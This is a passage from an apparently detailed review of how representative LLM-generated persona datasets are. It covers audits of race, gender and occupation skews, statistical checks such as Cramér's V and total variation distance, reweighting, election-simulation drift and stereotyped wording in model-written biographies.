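The age result is less convincing than the rest. The questionnaire answers came from an earlier simulation of university students with an average age of about 19, so personas around 30 are older than the people they were loosely modelled on. But students' personality answers could not justify leaving out almost all Black people.

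van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, ran a much larger audit with an explicit benchmark. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, then compared them with official labour statistics. On average, the share of Black workers was 9 percentage points too low and that of white workers 31 points too low. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. Some occupations were extreme. For example, 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

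The shortfall of white workers is probably overstated. US labour statistics treat Hispanic as an ethnicity that people can have alongside any race, so they count many Hispanic workers as white too. The models gave more than 99% of personas a single label, so a persona labelled only "Hispanic" lowers the white share even if the official figures would count the same person as white. The four differences add up to −11 points instead of zero, roughly what this double counting would produce. Without it, the white shortfall might be closer to 20 points.

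The same problem affects another of the paper's findings, that models generate almost no mixed-race workers. Van der Linden and colleagues infer from the overlapping categories that about a third of real cooks are multiracial, but most of these are probably Hispanic people whom the statistics also count as white.

The under-representation of Black workers is harder to explain away. Black people make up roughly an eighth of the US workforce, so a shortfall of nine percentage points leaves most of them out.

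These two audits suggest that researchers can't measure a model's demographic skew once and correct for it. Nearly all the personas were white when GPT-4o worked from personality answers, but white people were under-represented when GPT-4 worked from job titles. The audits differed in both model and prompt, so it's unclear which matters more. Black people were scarce in both. These models have since been superseded, and current ones may well have different skews.

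### Gender depends on how the researcher asks

Salminen and colleagues left gender open for 150 of their personas and got exactly 75 men and 75 women. Independent random draws would produce an exact tie only about 6.5% of the time. The team first asked GPT-4 for a list of 30 short personas and then had it expand each one. This probably explains the tie, because the earlier entries in a list are available to the model and it can balance later ones against them. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, GPT-4o also began with short personas, and their genders alternated.

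van der Linden and colleagues made every request separately to prevent this, and most of the variety disappeared. With DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. With GPT-4, 99% did. The models didn't always choose the real majority, either. Women are 23% of chefs in the official statistics but a majority of the chefs that each of the four models wrote, and Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with a real figure of 20%. Averaged over all occupations, women were only modestly over-represented, so the overall total hides errors that run in opposite directions.

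A model can generate many personas from a group and still portray that group unfairly. In Amidei and colleagues' audit, about 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary, far above the 2.0% in PersonaFactory. When the team changed the questionnaire answers to give the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, GPT-4o's non-binary share rose to 89% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 3% to 97%. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to being non-binary, and they worry that the models are reproducing a harmful stereotype.

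### Three ways to be missing

A group can be missing from a persona set in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The profiles may never specify the attribute that defines the group, the set may include too few of its members, or personas may be labeled as members without otherwise reflecting the group.

**The attribute is never specified.** PersonaFactory's background layer has no field for race, religion, disability or income. One of the short biographies might describe a wheelchair user, but nobody can look up how many do. When a trait is left out, the model may supply its own default, as GPT-4 did with American names. The remedy is to add the attribute, ideally with values drawn from data about the target population.

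**The group is below its share.** Researchers can often correct this with weights. Each persona in a group gets the weight

w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the set).

In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) compared the Korean edition of Nemotron-Personas with official population figures. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the personas and 16.30% of registered adults in April 2026, so matching on age alone would give each of these personas a weight of about 1.07. For any group defined by sex, age band and province, the set's share is within 1.81 percentage points of the official one. The set matches less well on education and marital status, which the next section discusses.

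Weighting doesn't work when a group is nearly absent. Black people are about 13.6% of the US population but only 0.05% of GPT-4o's personas in Amidei and colleagues' audit, or about four of 8,260. Each of the four would need a weight of about 270, so any oddity in one persona would be attributed to millions of people. A group with no personas can't be weighted at all. Song and Hong avoided this problem because each of their 204 combinations of sex, age band and province contained at least 246 personas.

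**The group is present only as a label.** *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tests models with 41 personas in nine groups, taken mostly from earlier studies, with some added to make the set more inclusive. The personas are short labels such as "a lawyer" or "a chef". A set like this can pass a check for whether disabled people are present just by including "a disabled person". That label covers both a deaf student and a retired miner with lung disease, who have little in common, and it doesn't specify which of them, if either, the model should portray. Giving the label more weight doesn't help, because it adds no information about the person. The set needs several different disabled people, each with an age, a job and opinions.

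### When over-sampling is right

Over-representing a small group is often the right choice. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses 18 personas chosen to cover a broad range of backgrounds and beliefs, including opposed ideologies. Their average does not represent a national average, but researchers can use them to test whether a model treats very different people differently.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of users, and an assistant gives bad advice to 20% of its members but only 5% of everyone else. A fairness test has to detect this gap, but a set of 1,000 personas that matches the user population has only 10 members of the group. The standard error of the assistant's failure rate for the group is then √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the problem. With 500 members of the group and 500 other people, the standard error falls to about 1.8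 points.

The same balanced set badly overestimates how often the assistant fails overall. Its average failure rate is 12.5%, while the true rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.15%. Researchers can correct this with weights if they know the small group's real share. Each member of that group gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and everyone else gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, which brings the average to 5.15%.

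The correction reduces precision somewhat. Survey researchers measure this loss with the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / 1,960, or about 510, so the 1,000 weighted personas give about as much information about the whole population as 510 unweighted ones. This loss is reasonable because the gap would otherwise not be visible at all.

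These calculations assume that the 500 extra personas are 500 different people. If the personas are copies of one label, the small standard error applies only to the model's responses to that label.

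## Does matching census totals make a persona set representative?

A hypothetical town has 50 builders, 10% of whom are women, and 50 nurses, 90% of whom are women. If a researcher assigns jobs to personas independently of sex, the persona set can match the town's totals for job and sex exactly, but women will make up half of the builders and half of the nurses.

Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes go together. It runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the strongest possible association). It compares the number of people in each cell of a table, O, with the number E that the cell would hold if the attributes were unrelated:

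χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. In the town every E is 25. The real counts are 5, 45, 45 and 5, each 20 away from 25, so χ² = 4 × 20² / 25 = 64 and V = √(64 / 100) = 0.8. In the persona set every count is 25, so V is 0.

Filtering out implausible people wouldn't help, because female builders and male nurses are plausible. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) makes a similar criticism of using language models to remove invalid combinations of traits. The filter removes impossible people but doesn't correct the proportions of those who remain.

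Published checks often test little beyond the totals. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), which introduces a set of invented people for testing AI agents, compares their age by sex, education and marital status with public tables for five countries. Its target allowed each category to be off by up to 10 percentage points, and the paper states that this check doesn't validate joint distributions.

### An audit of a million Korean personas

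NVIDIA bases its Nemotron-Personas sets on official statistics, and its developer note calls the correlations between traits "statistically faithful". Bae tested the Korean edition, which has one million adults aged 19 to 99, starting from the independence assumptions that NVIDIA discloses on the dataset card. For each combination of attributes involved, Bae divided V among the personas by V in an official table and counted a ratio below 0.7 as a failure. Where no suitable official table existed, Bae built a rough one from known rules, such as who has to do military service.

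The personas match official totals very closely on age, sex and province. The share of women is within 0.06 percentage points, and the average error across provinces is also 0.06 points. The match on education is worse: the share of personas with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 points too high, and the share with graduate degrees is 2.4 points too high.

Unmarried people are underrepresented by 9.3 percentage points, but this figure is doubtful. In the same paper, a comparison restricted to adults shows a shortfall of only 2.0 points for men and 2.9 for women. The larger figure may come from reference data that cover a different population.

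The combinations look quite different:

| Combination | V in personas | V in reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Degree field and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and labour force participation | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

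The set keeps a bit more than half (0.58) of the real association between sex and occupation. In the imaginary town, this would mean that about 27% of builders were women instead of 10%. The Korean figures are similar. In the three most male-dominated occupational classes, women's share is 2.1 to 3.0 times the official one, while some majority-female classes have too few women.

| Occupation class | Women among personas | Women in official statistics |
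|---|---|---|
| Plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Professionals | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Elementary occupations (cleaners, guards) | 42.7% | 51.4% |

South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26–29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, only 1.13% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, and the share peaks at 1.70% for men aged 31 to 35. The age bands differ, but even if nobody aged 23 to 25 were serving, about 15% of real men aged 19 to 25 would be.

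The total number of soldiers doesn't show whether their ages are realistic. The card for an extended version of the set, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, puts soldiers at about 1% of employed personas and notes that most of them are in the army, as in real life. Those figures are of little use to someone simulating young Korean men if a 33-year-old persona is more likely to be a soldier than a 20-year-old one.

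Of the three failures, the mismatch between degree and occupation is the worst. In a survey of recent graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked in professional jobs, compared with 40% of personas with the same degrees. For health and welfare degrees, the figures are 80% and 44%. Personas with engineering degrees are too often clerks (44% instead of 19%) and too rarely plant and machine operators (4% instead of 18%).

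Comparing new graduates with personas of all ages isn't entirely fair, since people change jobs. So Bae repeated the comparison with personas aged 23 to 26 who had four-year degrees. The shortfall of engineers in plant and machine jobs stayed at about 14 points, and the gaps for education, health and computing degrees widened.

Bae chose the name and marital status comparisons in advance as controls, expecting the personas to pass both. First names that were fashionable before 1950 belong to 14% of the personas born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born from 1990 to 2007. NVIDIA probably sampled the combinations tested in both controls from official tables, so the passes mostly show that the method doesn't fail every comparison.

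Labour force participation also passes, with an overall association about as strong as in real life, but this isn't reassuring because the rates for some age groups are far off. Among men under 30, 61% of personas are in the labour force, compared with 45% of real men. Among people over 60, participation is about 13 points too low for both sexes. Bae counted job-seekers as outside the labour force, while official statistics count them as inside it. Correcting this could close part of the gap for older people, but it would widen the gap for young men.

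V can miss errors like these because it doesn't show the direction of an association. If 90% of the town's builders and 10% of its nurses were women, V would still be 0.8. The actual shares therefore need to be checked even when the ratio is high.

### How much of this depends on the method?

Bae first had to sort 2,120 free-text job titles into nine official classes. The main result uses automatic rules, which give a ratio of 0.58 for sex and occupation. Bae also reviewed 757 of the titles by hand and, for example, moved building guards from service work to elementary occupations. The ratio rises to 0.725 with the reviewed titles alone, and to 0.713 when the automatic rules classify the rest. Both are above 0.7, so the combination of sex and occupation would pass.

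The cut-off is only a rule of thumb, and the unusual shares remain after the change. With the reviewed titles, women are still 29% of plant and machine operators, 29% of craft workers and 39% of managers. The personas therefore seem to understate occupational segregation, though it is uncertain by how much.

Bae also changed up to 20% of the job classifications at random, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 in all 100 trials. Random sorting errors mix men's and women's jobs together, which tends to lower V, so this result gives less support than it seems to. Errors in the automatic rules, which sorted only 25 of 35 official class names correctly, may have made the original ratio too low for the same reason.

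The assumption that NVIDIA disclosed, described earlier, doesn't by itself explain the errors Bae's audit found in the two-way tables of occupation by sex and occupation by field of study. The assumption rules out only combined effects on occupation, such as that of sex and field of study together. A model without combined effects can still reproduce the exact number of women and the exact number of engineering graduates in every occupation.

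Bae suggests three possible causes: a deliberate choice by NVIDIA, the language model's tendency toward the average, or default settings in the sampling software. The language model seems the least likely cause, because NVIDIA describes a pipeline in which a statistical network draws the occupation before the model writes anything. NVIDIA could probably settle the question by publishing the network.

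### Other countries and PersonaHub

The results vary by country. For six national sets, Bae counted the occupation classes in which women's share was less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the official share. The count was 5 of 10 in the United States, 4 of 9 in South Korea, 4 of 8 in India, 4 of 7 in Singapore, 1 of 6 in Brazil and 0 of 6 in France. The job labels in a seventh set, Japan's, were too unusual to compare by occupation, so Bae compared industries instead and found 2 of 7 outside that range.

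The largest error is for American construction labourers, among whom women's share is 46.5 points too high, or 12.5 times the official figure. That works out to women being about half of the labourers in the set and 4% of real ones, very close to the example of the imaginary builders. On its US card, NVIDIA gives a different independence assumption as an example, that occupation doesn't depend on postal area once education, age and sex are known, so someone who checked only that assumption would miss the problem.

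According to the dataset card for its Japanese personas, NVIDIA assumes that occupation is independent of education among people of the same prefecture and sex. Taken literally, this means a man who left school at 15 is as likely to be a doctor as a male university graduate from the same prefecture. The Singapore card describes much the same assumption, but among people of the same district, age and sex.

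The country counts are not a ranking, because they depend on how broad the occupation classes are and which official source is used. The French set has only eight occupation labels, and broad classes hide errors. When Bae merged the Korean classes into six, the count fell from 4 of 9 to 2 of 6. Switching from a 2023–24 labour survey to the 2011 census raised India's count from 4 to 7. Bae links this increase to the age of the census, but NVIDIA based the Indian set on that same census, so the switch should have improved the match. NVIDIA also had to expand the census's 26 broad occupation categories into finer ones, which may partly explain the increase.

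Bae's check of PersonaHub, the huge collection written from web text, uses much less data. Of a million "elite" persona descriptions, only 1,591 clearly stated both a sex and one of the occupations Bae examined. In this sample V was 0.208, compared with 0.594 for the same occupations in US statistics. Women's share was about 1.5 times the US figure among software developers and a fifth below it among teachers.

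These 1,591 could easily be atypical. A writer is more likely to mention that a software developer is a woman than that one is a man, and a language model trained on human writing may do the same. Ge and colleagues also don't claim that PersonaHub matches the US population, so we can't infer much from its low ratio about how well it does what they built it for.

### Which population, and when?

Even a simple check of sex, age and province depends on the official table a researcher picks. Song and Hong compared the Korean personas with several, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

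D = ½ Σ |q − p|

The share of any group made up of these cells differs by at most D between the two populations. In the imaginary town, D is ½ × 4 × 0.20 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. Female builders and male nurses together show this largest difference, as they make up 10% of the town and 50% of its persona set.

The 1.81-point distance in the previous section is measured against South Korea's resident register for April 2026. Against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, the distance is 0.56 points. Across 19 months of the register, it ranges from 0.75 to 2.22 points.

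Most of this comes from changes in the real population. The register changed by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026, more than twice the initial gap between it and the personas. In January 2025, people aged 70 and over were 15.20% of registered adults, almost exactly their share of the personas. The shortage of older people noted in the previous section therefore arose almost entirely because South Korea aged while the dataset stayed the same.

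The fit also depends on how the population is defined. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and leaves out foreign residents, while the full census does the reverse. With 2024 data, the personas' distance from Korean nationals in the census was 0.56 points, compared with 0.83 from the register and 1.42 from the full census. The register is the natural choice for an election poll, but the full census, which the personas fit worst, is probably better for a chatbot that anyone living in South Korea might use.

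All of these distances are small. Song and Hong equate 1.81 points to the margin of error of a survey with about 2,900 respondents, though unlike a margin of error, this discrepancy doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The personas also keep most of the association between sex, age and province, but this is an easier test than occupation because the three attributes are only weakly related in the first place. If they were independent, the distance would still be only 5.2 points.

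### What reweighting repairs

Researchers who have an official table can reweight a persona set after its release. Raking adjusts the weights to match the official totals for one attribute at a time, cycling through the attributes until all the totals match. It needs only marginals. Cell poststratification applies the previous section's weight formula to every combination of attributes, so it needs the joint table.

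Raking can't fix the persona set for the imaginary town. The set's totals already match the town's, so every weight stays at 1. Even when the totals are wrong, raking multiplies whole rows and columns by constants, which doesn't change the odds ratio in a two-by-two table. The odds of being a nurse rather than a builder are 9 to 1 for the town's women and 1 to 9 for its men, so the town's odds ratio is 81. The persona set's odds ratio is 1, and raking can't raise it to 81.

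Cell weights do work. Each woman builder and male nurse gets a weight of 5/25 = 0.2, and everyone else gets 45/25 = 1.8. The weighting makes estimates less precise, because the 100 weighted personas provide about as much information as 61 unweighted ones.

For the Korean set, Song and Hong found that raking reduced the distance from the April 2026 register from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Cell weights reduced it to zero by construction, with almost no loss of precision because the weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24. With single years of age instead of ten-year bands, cell weights would no longer fully work, because 25 of the 2,754 cells were empty.

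These weights correct only for sex, age and province. A researcher could instead use a table of sex by occupation, and Bae recommends reweighting with official occupation figures for analyses that depend on people's jobs. A female machine operator would then have a weight of about a third (9.7/29.3), and a male one about 1.3. But the distribution of degrees would still be wrong, and correcting everything at once would require a joint table that nobody publishes.

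Reweighting also doesn't change the personas' text. Each soldier would need a weight of about 13 to bring soldiers up to 15% of men aged 19 to 25. If a soldier's biography describes a career officer, it still wouldn't represent conscripts at that weight.

### Right people, wrong answers

Correct demographics don't guarantee realistic answers either. For *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) drew about 8,000 of the Korean personas for each of two models, balanced them by sex and age, and then weighted them to match the population. The personas answered questions about digital services, such as whether they had used generative AI or YouTube. Their results differed from those of a large national survey by 14–19 percentage points on average.

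Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE made different mistakes with the same persona set. Gemini followed stereotypes about age, while EXAONE seemed to lean toward saying yes. The mix of people in the set therefore can't be the only cause.

Kim and Cho then used 30% of the real survey responses to correct the personas' answers. This cut the error for groups defined by sex and age to under 5 points, but using those real responses alone gave an error of 3.6 points.

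Realistic totals don't show that the individual personas are realistic. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, built panels of up to 500 personas by assigning each attribute independently from one-way totals. Each persona ticked the survey options that applied to it. On average, the panel's total for an option differed from the published figure by 12.4 points. Asking the same model, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option gave an error of 6.3 points and did better in all nine comparisons.

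Personas did much better when they gave a probability for each option instead of ticking one, with an average error of 5.3 points. They still did better than asking the model directly in only four of the nine comparisons. If a model can get close to the published totals without simulating anyone, matching them is poor evidence that it has simulated individuals well.

### When are totals enough?

Suppose an assistant gives bad advice to 20% of the town's builders and 5% of its nurses, regardless of sex. The persona set gives the correct overall failure rate, 12.5%, because half of its members are builders. But it also gives 12.5% for both men and women, when the real rates are 18.5% for men and 6.5% for women, since most of the men are builders. A test of fairness between men and women that used the persona set would therefore miss a gap of 12 points.

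The overall failure rate can also be wrong if a problem affects one combination of traits more than others. If the assistant fails 30% of women builders and 10% of everyone else, its true failure rate is 11%. The persona set, which has five times the true share of women builders, gives 15%.

Matching census marginals is enough to estimate an average when the effects of the attributes simply add together. It is also enough when the personas aren't used to estimate anything about a population. Bae considers the Korean set suitable for testing software pipelines, drafting prompts and adding variety to generated data. An unlikely combination of attributes, such as a woman who operates a crane, does no harm in those uses.

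Studies that compare groups, or look at people with a particular combination of traits, usually need the joint distribution. Examples include testing whether an assistant serves women in manual jobs as well as it serves men, and how graduates in different fields respond to career advice. The set also needs enough records of each relevant combination. In the Korean set, 89,215 records share their sex, age band, province, education and occupation with fewer than four others, so a researcher looking for a very specific kind of person may find only one or two.

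Bae also trained a simple model on the personas to predict occupation from sex, age and education. Its predictions matched the occupations of other personas almost perfectly, with a total variation distance of 0.1 points, but the distance was 15.9 points for 816 real workers in a Korean social survey. Bae recommends using real surveys instead of personas for population rates and attitudes.

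## What changes when a language model writes the persona's details?

Census tables cover only a few attributes, so researchers who want more detailed personas usually have a language model invent the rest. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, a position paper by Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University, shows how this can affect results. The team started with people sampled from census data and had models write progressively more about them.

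### From census fields to life stories

The paper defines four types of persona.

| Type | What it contains | Where the details come from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Census distributions |
| Objective | Adds facts such as income, education and marital status | A model picks from lists of options |
| Subjective | Adds personality scores, political views and religion | A model writes mostly open-ended answers |
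| Descriptive | A free narrative about the person | A model writes everything beyond the census fields |

The team sampled 1,000 people per state and used six open models to produce about a million personas. These probably don't represent a million different people. The 48 mainland states give 48,000 people, and three versions of each person from each of the six models would make 864,000 personas.

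Models then voted as the personas in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The more of a persona a model had written, the further the simulated results were from the real ones. With the free narratives, the Democrat won every state in the simulated 2024 election, although Donald Trump won 31 states in the real one. The 2024 election is the fairest of the three tests, because the earlier results were probably in the models' training data.

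The personas also answered 500 questions from OpinionQA, a benchmark built from Pew Research Center surveys. The team scored the answers with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to match real people's:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over the options k.

F(k) is the share of real people who choose option k or a lower one, and G(k) is the same share among personas. If 10% of the personas' answers on a 5-point scale are one step too high, W is 0.1. If the same 10% are at the opposite end of the scale from where they should be, W is 0.4. The total variation distance, described in the previous section, is 10 percentage points in both cases.

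Some of the drift appears in answers to questions that don't mention politics. As models wrote more of the persona, preferences shifted toward environmentally friendly cars, liberal arts degrees and artistic films. The persona text also became more positive.

### Is the bias in the writing or the voting?

The model that writes the personas may cause a Democratic sweep by inventing too many people who would vote Democratic, which is an error in P(B) in Argyle and colleagues' formula. The model that plays the personas may also cause one by voting Democratic too readily regardless of the persona's text, which is an error in P(V | B). If one model does both jobs, it is impossible to tell from the votes which error caused the sweep, so Ang Li and colleagues also had one model write the personas and another play them.

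An invented example shows what such a test can separate. Suppose the true Democratic share is 50%, and two writers and two voters give these results:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | 70% | 65% |
| Writer 2 | 60% | 55% |

Changing the writer moves the result by 10 points, and changing the voter moves it by 5, but even the best pair of writer and voter is 5 points too high. The test measures differences between models well, but it can't show whether the remaining 5 points come from a bias that both writers share or one that both voters share.

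The voting model can also skew the result, even when the personas are accurate. If the model that writes the personas gives the right number of them a degree, but the voting model has nearly every graduate vote Democratic, adding education would move the result to the left. To rule this out, researchers would need a control group of personas with the same fields filled in from real people's records.

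The cross-model test is still useful because it can rule out that models drift only on text they wrote themselves, but the team doesn't quantify how much of the error comes from each job. The direction of the drift also varies by model, since Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, leaned right.

### Does the drift survive in newer models?

All six models are now old. The closest thing to a newer replication is Li and Yao's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), which had GPT-4.1 vote in the 2024 election as the Columbia personas from nine states. Three of the states were safely Republican, three were safely Democratic and three were swing states. With meta personas, GPT-4.1 chose the right winner in eight states. With objective personas, it was right in only five, and the Democratic share was higher in all nine.

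Trump won six of these states, the three swing states plus Alabama, Texas and Wyoming. If the extra detail only ever helped the Democrats, all four mistakes were in those six states, so the personas in at least one of Alabama, Texas and Wyoming must have chosen Kamala Harris. That is a large error for personas whose extra attributes don't include political views. The error also can't come from GPT-4.1's leanings alone, because GPT-4.1 generated the votes in both conditions.

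Llama 3.1 had written the extra attributes, though, so this tests a newer model only as the voter, not as the writer. GPT-4.1 has since been superseded too. I expect some drift in current models, but its direction and size could easily be different.

The score of eight out of nine also makes the meta personas look more accurate than they were. In California, 98.2% of them voted for Harris and none for Trump, compared with 58.7% and 38.5% of real voters. All the Black personas voted for Harris, compared with about 83% of real Black voters. With little other information, GPT-4.1 seems to have inferred votes almost directly from state and race. Leaving out model-written detail may avoid one bias, but it doesn't produce realistic voters.

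### More detail, or more invented detail?

Li and Yao suggest that too much information in a persona may mislead the model, but their own experiment on health opinions points to a different explanation. They had GPT-4.1 predict the answers of 100 people from a Pew survey, first from 33 attributes and then with 30 more about their health habits and beliefs. The people themselves provided all of these details.

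| Question | Share giving the more common answer | Accuracy with 33 attributes | Accuracy with 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do childhood vaccines' benefits outweigh the risks? | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| Do COVID-19 vaccines' benefits outweigh the risks? | 68% | 82% | 88% |
| Should schools require vaccination? | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| Are medical treatments worth the costs? | 51% | 59% | 75% |

On childhood vaccines, the first version of the personas was no more accurate than giving everyone the more common answer. Adding details raised accuracy on all four questions, most clearly on vaccines. The test is a little easy, because someone's vaccination habits nearly reveal their opinion of vaccines. Still, longer personas can help when the extra details are true and relevant.

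Real details don't always help, either. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, lowered performance on tasks with objective answers by up to 30 percentage points. An invented hobby could therefore make results worse even if it is plausible for the person.

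Statements about politics seem to affect a persona's behavior especially strongly. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from a US election survey and put them on a simulated social network. With full personas, the network split almost completely by party. Removing a few explicitly partisan statements brought the number of ties between parties close to that on real Twitter, even though the personas kept their ideology and their views on which problems matter most. Adding non-political preferences didn't reduce the polarization. If a model writes "progressive" in the political views field, that one word may well affect the voting model's choices more than the rest of the biography.

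A model can also lose information when it turns real data into prose. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares personas that models wrote from people's survey answers, with and without their true demographic traits. Including the traits didn't consistently improve the simulation. Descriptions that included them tended to begin by listing them, and the paper suggests that this may have made the descriptions shallower, with less about how the person behaves.

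Backstories can also create variety that comes from inconsistent answers rather than from stable, distinctive opinions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested three kinds of backstory on Qwen3.8, a recent open model. The backstories loosened the unrealistically tight links between a persona's opinions, but mainly by making each persona answer less consistently. When asked the same questions twice, the personas were only 33–59% as consistent as real people asked ten days apart. Making the personas answer consistently undid the improvement.

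### Stereotypes in the text

Votes and survey answers can reveal that a persona set is skewed, but not how its biographies portray people. To study that, many researchers use a method that Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky introduced in *Marked Personas* (2023). In linguistics, a marked form departs from an assumed default, as "male nurse" does from "nurse". The method compares personas from a marked group with personas from a default group, such as white people, to find words that distinguish them.

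Simply comparing frequencies would give too much importance to rare words, so the method adds counts from a background text. Let c₁ and c₂ be the number of times a word appears in the two groups' personas, and N₁ and N₂ the total number of words in each. The word appears p times in a background text of P words. Its score is

δ = [log((c₁ + p) / (N₁ + P − c₁ − p)) − log((c₂ + p) / (N₂ + P − c₂ − p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p)).

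A word counts as distinctive if its score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose each group's personas contain 10,000 words and both groups' text combined serves as the background. If "heritage" appears 60 times in one group and 10 times in the other, its score is about 3.4. If "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) appears twice in one group and never in the other, its score is only 0.8, because two uses could easily occur by chance.

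Real groups write about different things, so a distinctive word isn't necessarily a stereotype. To compare personas with human text, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as people with the same traits. The prompts gave race alone, race and age, race with age and gender, or a full profile that also included occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 people, three models and four prompts, this produced 1,512 personas.

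These are some of the words that set each group apart from white personas or white participants:

| Group | In model-written personas | In people's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, justice, jazz, atlanta | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, business, festival, native |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
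| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, lord, god |

The models' words read like a summary of each group's culture, while people mostly wrote about their jobs, interests and families. Some of the human words, such as "math" and "anime", also fit stereotypes. Each of these groups had only 21 to 28 people, so one or two enthusiasts could have put "anime" on the list.

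The comparison isn't entirely fair. Every prompt specified a race, and in one condition it specified nothing else. The human questions didn't mention race, so participants had no particular reason to bring it up. But the models still emphasized race when given full profiles, when they could have written about the person's job or relationship instead. Asking people to describe themselves from the same list of traits would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the prompt.

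Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the texts within each group differed in meaning. These are the scores when the models knew only the person's race:

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The published scores seem too high for the paper's definition, which is the average distance between pairs of texts, measured as one minus their cosine similarity. For a large group, that average can't be much above 1. The published scores may be double the defined value, which wouldn't change the order of the groups. People's descriptions were about equally varied in every group, but the models' personas showed much more within-group flattening, or loss of variety, for the four minority groups than for white people.

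Across all groups, the diversity score rose from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with the full profile, which added five facts about each person. People scored 1.910, so the full profile closed about a third of the gap.

### From a questionnaire to a whole person

In Amidei and colleagues' audit, models invented people from simulated answers to a personality questionnaire, and the personas' politics varied a lot by model. About 65% of GPT-4o's personas were centrists, 35% were progressives and only 0.1% were conservatives. GPT-3.5 produced no conservatives. Conservatives made up roughly a third of one Llama model's personas and more than two fifths of the other's. As with Yi-34B, the choice of model can change the political mix even when every model gets the same instructions.

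When psychoticism was set to its maximum, no conservatives remained among any of the five models' personas. The share of progressives rose from 35% to 98% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues note that some research does link psychoticism to liberal views, but a real correlation would hardly eliminate every conservative.

The questions may explain part of this. Despite its name, the psychoticism scale in this questionnaire is largely about convention. A person with the maximum score would take drugs with strange effects, prefers their own way to society's rules, and thinks marriage is old-fashioned and "should be done away with". It is fairly reasonable to guess that this person is progressive, but much less reasonable to make nearly all such people non-binary, as Claude did, so the concern about stereotyping remains.

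The personas kept the personality they started with. When they retook the questionnaire, their average scores were usually close to the original ones. This is partly because the biographies repeated the questions. One, for example, described a person who "rarely stays in the background during social occasions".

On a second personality test, all five models' personas varied more in extraversion than the original simulated population, but less in agreeableness and conscientiousness. The spread of extraversion scores on a 5-point scale was 0.71 points in the original population and about 1.5 for the personas of GPT-4o, Claude and the larger Llama model. The biographies had apparently turned mild introverts and extraverts into strong ones.

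### Everyone is a little too happy

This positive tone makes stereotypes harder to notice. Words such as "resilient" and "vibrant" are compliments, but a model that keeps calling Black people resilient also keeps giving them hardships to overcome. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study, a sentiment classifier gave the Hispanic personas an average score of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic people's descriptions of themselves. A filter for insults or negative language would easily pass these personas.

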